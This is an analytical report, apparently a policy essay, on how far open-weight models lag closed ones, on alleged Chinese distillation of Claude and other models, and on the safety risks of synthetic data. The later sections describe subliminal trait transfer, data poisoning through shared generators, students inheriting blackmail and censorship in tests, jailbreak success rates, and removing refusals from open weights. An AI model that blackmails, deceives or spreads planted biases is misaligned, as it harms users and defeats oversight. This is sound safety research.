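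The early figures are less certain. Llama's 71-day lag starts from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the month Raschka's chart begins, so the real lag may have been longer. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues combined, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out that December, seven months later.

Other researchers measured the gap differently. Epoch AI used an index of many tests and averaged the gap over time. Dborin, in *Prediction*, compared 18 benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* separates nine public benchmarks from eight whose questions are private. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at hacking skills. Mozilla used METR's data on the longest tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person.

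| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | just under 5 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

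The lag is about twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer than they are. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models may also cope less well with unfamiliar work, citing a UK AI Security Institute study that found a larger gap on some hacking tests than on its narrow ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

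It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch AI's average has been four months since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier analysis. Mozilla's figures point the other way. Closed models complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do, and that length doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months

For open models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a small change in either rate would change that estimate a lot.

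### What Anthropic counted

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of Anthropic's terms. They mostly wanted skills in which Claude was ahead, such as programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write answers to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors. MiniMax was still collecting exchanges when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to the new model.

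By September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the numbers were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges counted by February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no new count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
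| Zhipu | none reported | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

Lambert estimated from the February counts that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is 7 to 20 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to at most about 4 billion tokens. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and thought a small team had probably collected them without much of the company knowing.

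That verdict doesn't apply to the September figures. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February total, or 120 to 300 billion tokens on Lambert's assumptions. July was far too late to explain R1 or V3, so the count is relevant only to DeepSeek's later models.

All these token estimates are probably too high as measures of new training text. Agents resend their earlier work, so successive exchanges repeat much of the same material. Not all the exchanges went into training sets, either. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build reinforcement learning environments, which fits the more defensible version of Thompson's claim.

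Anthropic also reports significant gains from distillation in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were or whether they lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### Teachers newer than their students

American security agencies made a broader claim that same month. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which the agencies call Z.AI). The agencies write that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

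The agencies base this claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which they put at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. But scale alone can't establish that distillation was the core. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot pretrained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, so a few billion would be a tiny share. Yet DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers to turn ordinary models into good reasoners. To call distillation the core, the agencies would need to know how good the models would have been without it.

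Their list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 has a plainer problem. Lambert's timeline of open models puts V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve teachers on the list, at least eight came out after both:

- Claude 3.7, in February 2025
- previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in March and April
- Claude Sonnet 4, in May
- Grok 4, in July
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, in August
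- Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September

DeepSeek later released updated versions under the same names, and the agencies may have meant those. An update to R1 came out in May 2025 and could have learned from Claude 3.7 or Gemini 2.5. But this doesn't explain the whole list, because the agencies date the collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the last three models listed came out after that. The evidence behind the advisory may be sound but carelessly summarized, and a reader can't tell which entries to trust.

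The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks the dates make this unlikely. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026, 37 days before Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. For part of that time, American export controls restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Moonshot could have collected some of Fable 5's answers and fine-tuned on them in the last weeks before launch, but pretraining and most of the reinforcement learning must already have been under way.

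Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim about K3 either. Only one of its misuse cases involved Fable, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. Its account of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data taken from American models. The figure does omit this, but the data probably cost a modest amount. Even at $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for o1's output at the time, 10 billion tokens would have cost $600,000. The data may have saved DeepSeek far more than that in research, but nobody has measured the saving.

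### What Chinese documents describe

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its report, published by AsiaOne in November 2026, describes distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers have American models answer questions and write code, companies build software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the results for training smaller Chinese models.

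In one case from April 2025, Alibaba researchers who wanted better training material in languages other than Chinese had GPT-4 and GPT-4o generate it. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on the ones they kept. In another case, from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing a programming problem among several AI agents, and used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

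These are narrow skills passed to small models, and the teachers weren't always new. GPT-4o, for example, was almost two years old by February 2026. The documents therefore show that the practice is common and openly published, but they provide little evidence about whether the best Chinese models depend on the best American ones. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, especially to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but don't tell companies to distil American models.

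### Other explanations

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it came out. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies do train on Chinese models' outputs, but the ministry's comparison omits a difference in permission. Anthropic forbids what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing, while the developers of open-weight models generally invite others to build on them.

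Sources disagree about how much distillation contributed. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Kimi K3 is the strongest case for the second view. Moonshot says that changes to the model's design and better training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into performance. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert concluded that distillation from American models played at most a relatively small part. Lambert favours open models. Dean Ball works for OpenAI and so has less reason to defend a Chinese rival, but according to Lawfare he also said that K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation".

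Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, add a simple argument. If imitation were enough to build a leading model, anyone could collect answers from K3 or Zhipu's GLM and match them. Few developers have come close. Lambert and Brand suspect that Chinese companies have gained in other ways too:

- They have more computing power than a year earlier, partly from Chinese-made chips and partly from ways around export restrictions, including chips in other countries.
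- They serve fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can devote more of their chips to training.
- They are trying to catch up, which costs less than finding out what works.

ByteDance may have chosen not to distil rivals' models, which would make it a useful comparison. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, relays a report that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to train on rivals' outputs and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation, and models from several smaller companies that it did accuse have overtaken ByteDance's. This is what one would expect if distillation helped a lot, but ByteDance is a single company, and its models could be behind for other reasons.

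Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, attributes the pattern to access to data. China has no equivalent of the companies that pay experts to write training examples, so independent developers such as Moonshot use distillation instead. Developers inside large technology companies have their own data and need distillation less. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured, however, was by Alibaba, which weakens that last claim. The author expects that losing access to distillation would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, because China could build a data industry fairly easily.

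### Why a steady lag fits both views

A lag of about four months suggests that weaker developers can keep up with the leaders but can't get past them. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

The cause of a lag can't be inferred from its steadiness either. If followers improve only by distillation, they need a few months after each of the leader's releases to collect answers, train on them and release the result, so they always stay a few months behind. If nobody copies anybody, the lag follows the same rule as for developers with different budgets. It is log *R* / log *g* years, where *R* is the ratio of the leader's computation to the follower's and *g* is the factor by which effective computation grows each year, from bigger budgets and better methods together. This lag also stays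 constant as long as *R* and *g* do.

The length of the lag is more informative. If the leader uses ten times as much computation and effective computation grows tenfold a year, an independent follower should be a full year behind. A four-month lag would require effective computation to grow a thousandfold a year, or the leader's advantage to be about 2.2 times instead of ten. So either the gap in the size of training runs is much smaller than the gap in total computing power, or the followers are getting help. The first is plausible, because leading companies use many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Help could come from distillation, but also from published methods or from seeing which approaches succeed.

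The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. By Mozilla's figures, closed models are currently 4.4 months ahead and can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubled every 3 months instead of every 5.5, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

Differences between subjects might help separate the explanations. Open models are further behind in hacking than in general, and American companies guard that skill closely. Barry ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 highest among open-weight models for hacking. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's leading model and used Claude to grade them. This is consistent with distillation helping in a narrow field where a developer has few examples of its own. But GLM-5.3 is also good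 at programming in general, so it might have ranked first anyway.

### Small developers

The Chinese companies are small only compared with the American leaders. For a university group or a start-up, the cost depends mostly on whether someone else has already paid for pretraining.

The table gives rough estimates of computing costs, assuming six FLOP per parameter for each training token and H100 chips that perform 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $3.10 an hour. These estimates are not the developers' own figures, and they leave out the costs of salaries, experiments and producing the data.

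| Training | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning pass over R1's 800,000 examples, on an existing 32-billion-parameter model | R1's student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with R1's 79.8% | $1,700 |
| Pretraining Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters | Beat the best open models of its size on several tests | $2.4 million |
| Pretraining Inkling, with 41 billion parameters in use per token | About level with Kimi K2.5 | $24 million |

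DeepSeek itself trained the student in the first row, but a university could afford to repeat the work if it had the examples. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who bought o1's answers in 2024 needed even less money for training. They fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,750 examples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them would cost about $50 at the same rates. Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the Qwen model used in each case.

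Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that, like Olmo's developers, relied on public supercomputers. The consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Researchers can fully inspect the models from such projects, but none of them is close to the frontier.

The American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first major training effort, in July 2026. The company pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then fine-tuned it on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The fine-tuning took a small fraction of the post-training computation. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, which used more than 30 million rollouts, about six times as many as R1-Zero's training did.

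The finished model, Inkling, roughly matched K2.5, which was about six months old by then. It scored 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, against K2.5's 87.9%, and 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.8%. It did much better on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, scoring 63.8% against 51.3%. It did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, scoring 46.0% against 50.2% with search and other tools. Claude Fable 5 did much better than Inkling on SWE-Bench Pro, solving 80.0% of the problems against 54.3%. Thinking Machines says Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed.

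So a new company with enough money for chips got to within several months of the best open models without directly using a closed model's answers. But the American agencies accuse Moonshot of having trained on Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and if that is right, some of what Inkling learned from K2.5 may have come from those models.

Cursor, which makes programming software, built its coding model Composer 2 without paying to pretrain a model from scratch. It started with K2.5's weights, continued pretraining and added a great deal of reinforcement learning, according to a statement from Moonshot's Kimi team quoted by Willison (2026). For a company that wants a strong model for one purpose, downloading an existing model's weights can be more useful than training on its outputs.

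## Safety risks carried by synthetic data: lost safeguards, inherited traits and tampered data

Inkling and Composer 2 both build on Kimi K2.5, so a fault in K2.5 could have reached both. A student model may learn its teacher's skills but not its safeguards. It may also pick up unintended traits or deliberately planted errors. Developers who fear distillation hide their models' reasoning, which makes those models harder for outsiders to study.

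### Skills without safeguards

Anthropic argues that models built by distilling Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards, so dangerous abilities can spread without those protections. Its February 2026 report on distillation includes no test of this claim.

The argument is plausible because a student model doesn't automatically inherit its teacher's safeguards. A company can train a model to refuse harmful requests and also run separate filters on its servers to block dangerous exchanges. The student doesn't get the filters, because they are not part of the teacher model. It can learn to refuse from its teacher only if the training data includes refusals, and a developer that wants programming skill mostly collects answers to programming questions.

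Whoever writes the fine-tuning answers may largely determine how safe the student will be. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares finished Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both behaved much alike on tests of harmful requests, cheating and ethical dilemmas. The researchers warn against assuming that this holds for other companies' models.

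Government tests have found weak safeguards in leading Chinese models. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks on real software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

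Later that month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting similar work. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The gap in safeguards had been even clearer in 2025, when NIST, CAISI's parent agency, tested DeepSeek's models. The most secure of them responded to 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

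These results support Anthropic's concern about weak safeguards, but they don't show that distillation caused the weakness. The developers may have put less work into safety training. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, although American agencies accuse Zhipu of distillation too. A developer can also teach refusals with synthetic data, as the Olmo team did when it had R1 answer safety prompts.

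When a model's weights are open, users can remove its refusals, so the origin of its skills matters less. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. Anthropic could test its claim by comparing three copies of one base model: one trained on Claude's programming answers, one trained on those answers plus examples of Claude refusing harmful requests, and one trained on programming answers written by people.

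### A preference hidden in numbers

A student can also acquire traits that its training text never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers alone.

The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same one 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When a teacher gave harmful answers, its students began to do so too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

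Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the researchers failed to remove everything related to the trait. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers cannot pick out the ones linked to a trait better than chance. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that a simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

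A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has only two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its answer to number puzzles is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. Teacher and student both start with *a* = *b* = 0. Someone raises the teacher's *b* to 1 to make it like owls, which also raises its puzzle answer to 1. The student then trains to give the same puzzle answer. Both parameters affect that answer equally, so training changes them equally and stops at *a* = *b* = 0.5. The student ends up with half the teacher's liking for owls, even though it trained only on puzzle answers.

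Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind, which Tang, Anand and Paulo summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). In simplified form, let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how a small change in each parameter affects the model's outputs on the training prompts. If the student starts from the teacher's original parameters and takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared error, its parameters change by

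η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

which can never be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher whatever the prompts are about, unless the trait has no effect on the teacher's outputs for those prompts. The result doesn't say how far the student moves, and it gives no guarantee if the student starts from different parameters.

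### How fragile the effect is

Researchers disagree about whether subliminal learning would matter outside such experiments. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2026) examines activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers measured how a model's activations changed, on average, when they told it to love a particular animal. Adding this average change, called a steering vector, to an ordinary model's activations can make that model express the same preference.

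Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change an ordinary model's preferences, and students did not learn to prefer those animals from numbers either. Blank and colleagues think preferences rarely pass between different models because each model represents the same idea with different activations.

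Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blame a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original matrix of parameters, *W*₀, unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, to adjust it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here α controls the size of the adjustment, and *r*, the rank, controls how complex it can be. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but a rank of 8 requires training only 64,000.

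In their tests, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt included the standard instructions used in training. Without those instructions the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% from before fine-tuning.

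That October, however, Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They also trained tens of thousands of students to find out what teacher and student must have in common. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the target animal than every comparison student, and how much those students typically gained.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them |
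|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is usually tiny without one. Exceptions included a gain of 61 points in the last group. The contrast was smaller in another family of models, OLMo, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starting parameters and pretraining data.

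Van der Weijden and colleagues also found large differences between models. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect. Some of the Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred.

The effect may matter most when a company distils its own models, because teacher and student often share a starting point, as in Xiaomi's method of combining specialist models. That method uses on-policy distillation, which Tang and colleagues found transferred preferences more consistently, and with less training, than fine-tuning on numbers. Small developers may also be exposed, because many use LoRA to save money.

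Two papers describe possible defences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the teacher's text often fails to stop the transfer, but that a modified training method reduced it in five models and kept most of the intended improvement in mathematics. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detects hidden traits and prevents their transfer without making the student worse at its task. Both papers tested their methods on simple preferences for animals, so the methods may not work as well on traits such as dishonesty.

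### Traits that survive filtering

Ordinary answers can also carry unwanted traits between different models, and removing the obvious examples may not help. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, part of work on inherited traits that Nanda discussed in June 2026, describes an experiment with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set, with answers from different teacher models.

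The student trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro often expressed doubt that the year was 2026. It also resorted to blackmail in a contrived test that gave it access to a company's emails. Neither trait persisted in the student trained on the Olmo team's original answers.

The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates removed the confusion about the year. Doing the same for 540 prompts that involved role-play removed the blackmail. But deleting those prompts instead changed almost nothing. Milder versions of the behaviour in the remaining answers may have been enough to teach it, whereas a replacement answer gives the student a different example to follow.

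Google DeepMind considers this to be evidence against subliminal learning as the explanation, because the teacher and student had different starting parameters. Tang and colleagues later weakened that argument by showing that subliminal learning can occur between such models, but the effect was usually too small to be a likely explanation.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated the blackmail experiment with models from different companies. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been post-trained. Conmy fine-tuned it on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts, of which 844 seemed to involve role-play.

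| Nemotron's training | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all the prompts | 25.8% |
| Gemma's answers, without the role-play prompts | 26.2% |
| Gemma's answers, with a Qwen model answering the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

The trait did not pass to every student. When Conmy used Gemma's answers to fine-tune a Qwen model that had not been through post-training, the model blackmailed in at most 1% of runs.

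Conmy also tested whether Chinese censorship can pass to a model through training data. Qwen3.5-9B denied documented facts on sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, about 44% of the time. Training a small Llama model on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 prompts raised its denial rate from about 1% to 35%, even though Conmy had removed the only four answers that a filter flagged as sensitive. Follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible. The Olmo team's filter for Chinese political values could have missed similar material.

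### One source, many models

If many developers use the same model to generate data, their models share its errors. Suppose five models each have an independent 10% chance of getting a fact wrong. The chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.9%. If all five learned the fact from the same teacher model, that chance could be as high as 10%. Comparing the models' answers, or using one model to check another's work, would then be a poor way to catch the mistake.

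Someone could also plant a bias by tampering with a generator or with the data it has produced. They might need to control only a small part of the dataset. In Google DeepMind's experiment, using Gemini's answers for 89 of the 10,000 prompts was enough to increase blackmail by the student, although nobody had tampered with those answers.

Filtering may not catch planted material. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary text that the researchers had filtered. Conmy questions one such result, known as phantom transfer, because the filters may have missed indirect references. A filter for praise of London, for instance, could miss text about rain or fish and chips. If that explains the result, better filters would help.

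Attackers could also try to use subliminal learning, which leaves nothing obvious for a filter to find. Nief and colleagues raise this possibility but consider the channel unstable, because the effect depends heavily on the training settings and the prompt. An attacker would usually also need a teacher model closely related to the target's model, which is easier to get when many developers start from the same few open-weight models.

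Synthetic data has one security advantage over a web crawl, which can include pages posted by anyone. A developer can record which model wrote each document, from which prompt and source, and replace a bad batch. This doesn't protect against false statements in web pages used as sources, since a faithful rewrite will repeat them. Publishing a dataset lets more people look for faults, but it also spreads any they miss.

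Variety can be lost within a single line of models, and shared teachers may also make different models more alike. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, checked whether models gave contradictory accounts of their own identity and measured how similar different models' answers were. By these measures, most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and Doubao as the exceptions. The result for Doubao, a ByteDance model, fits the report that the company's founder banned training on rivals' outputs.

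But a model can give the wrong name without having trained on many of another model's answers. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes open models fine-tuned on GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's answers to only 1,000 everyday questions. The researchers had removed every answer that named a model or an AI company, yet the fine-tuned models often identified themselves as GPT or Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese. Models can also resemble one another because they learned from the same web pages, many of which now contain machine-written text. These similarities make shared errors more likely whatever their cause, but they are weak evidence that one company distilled another's model.

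### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model's intermediate steps show a student model how to reach an answer, which makes them valuable to anyone who wants to distil the reasoning model. Safety researchers can also check them for signs of deception, confusion or harmful plans. When a company hides the steps from rivals, it usually hides them from those researchers too.

OpenAI did not show its models' full reasoning by default, and accused DeepSeek of getting around this to obtain the reasoning for R1. Google showed Gemini's reasoning at first but soon hid it. Fear of distillation was the likely reason, according to Interconnects, which notes that prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini's.

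It is hard to measure how much safety research this has prevented, but Conmy's work provides a small example. Google DeepMind's researchers could check both Gemini's reasoning and its final answers for doubts about the date. Conmy tried to study the same trait from outside, but three Gemini Flash models showed no sign of it in a short test. The Gemini Pro models always reason before answering, but outsiders see only summaries of that reasoning, and Conmy did not trust the summaries. Partly for this reason, Conmy dropped the trait from the study without finding out whether it was absent or the test was too weak.

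Measures against distillation can also hinder research more directly. Anthropic now looks for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data. Distillers had used security research programmes and educational accounts to get access, so Anthropic has tightened identity checks for both. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions about Claude's reasoning could look much like a distiller.

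Researchers can still use open-weight models to study many general problems with reasoning, but not faults that appear only in the newest closed models. Companies can also give selected outsiders more access than the public gets, as Anthropic did with METR. But when Gemini displayed its reasoning openly, anyone with an account could study it, without having to be chosen by the company.

Limits on fine-tuning, like hidden reasoning, restrict outside research. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat Cloud's main experiment on subliminal learning with the original model, because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for GPT-4.1. They don't link this change to distillation, but it means outsiders can no longer directly check one of the best-known results in the field.

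### Using data to make models safer

The methods that pass on bad traits can also correct them. After filtering failed to stop the transfer of censorship, Conmy generated 660 questions about China and added them to the 20,000 prompts, where they made up about 3% of the training data. The Llama student's denials of documented facts fell from over 30% to about 5% when a more honest model, Gemma 3, answered the new questions, but rose to 48% when Qwen answered them.

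This is cheap. In a related experiment on negative emotion, Conmy spent about $3 generating a teacher's answers and $30 training the student, not counting the cost of filtering. But in the honesty experiment, the new questions covered the same broad subject as the test, so the student may have become more honest only about China. Conmy compares such repairs to whack-a-mole. A developer also has to know about a fault before writing examples to correct it.

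Developers can also leave hazardous material out of training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks to limit misuse of the open-weight release. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

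| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's task failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Harmless-looking training data can also raise a model's harmful abilities, so removing openly dangerous material has limited effect.

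The benefit also depends on what other developers release. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open-weight model, scored higher than the released version of K3.1 Pro, so someone looking for a hacking tool could download it instead. Even so, restoring missing knowledge should be harder than removing refusals, because the user has to find suitable training data and pay for more training. Cheap synthetic data reduces that advantage wherever another model can be used to generate the missing examples.

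## What laws and company rules can do

Laws on advanced AI mostly apply to models based on how much computation was used to train them. A distilled model, which learns from a stronger one, can need much less, so it may fall outside rules that cover the stronger model. The European Union (EU) counts some of the computation used to make synthetic data, while New York dropped a clause that would have covered distilled models directly. Governments and companies can also restrict access to models' outputs or to chips, or prepare for capabilities to spread.

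### Why lawmakers count computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives three main reasons for using training computation to decide which models need scrutiny. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, outsiders can check the figure against the chips used, and only well-funded companies reach high totals.

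The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Regulating models by the computation used to train them works only if computation is a good guide to what a model can do, and distillation makes it less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took less than half the EU's threshold for training computation. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 took a tiny fraction of that.

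Extra inference causes a similar problem. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In practice the gains often level off well before that. Regulators could add inference to the total, but then the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, depending on how each uses it.

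The EU threshold also covers more and more ordinary models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would make the workload manageable, but it would exempt more distilled models.

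### What the EU counts

The AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards a model's total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count it:

- If the synthetic data is private, the developer counts the computation used to generate it, including any output it threw away. A developer that generates 100 answers and keeps 10 counts all 100.
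- If the data is public, the developer doesn't have to count the computation used to generate it, because people may be unable to tell it from other public text.
- A developer that builds on an existing model's weights counts the computation that went into those weights.
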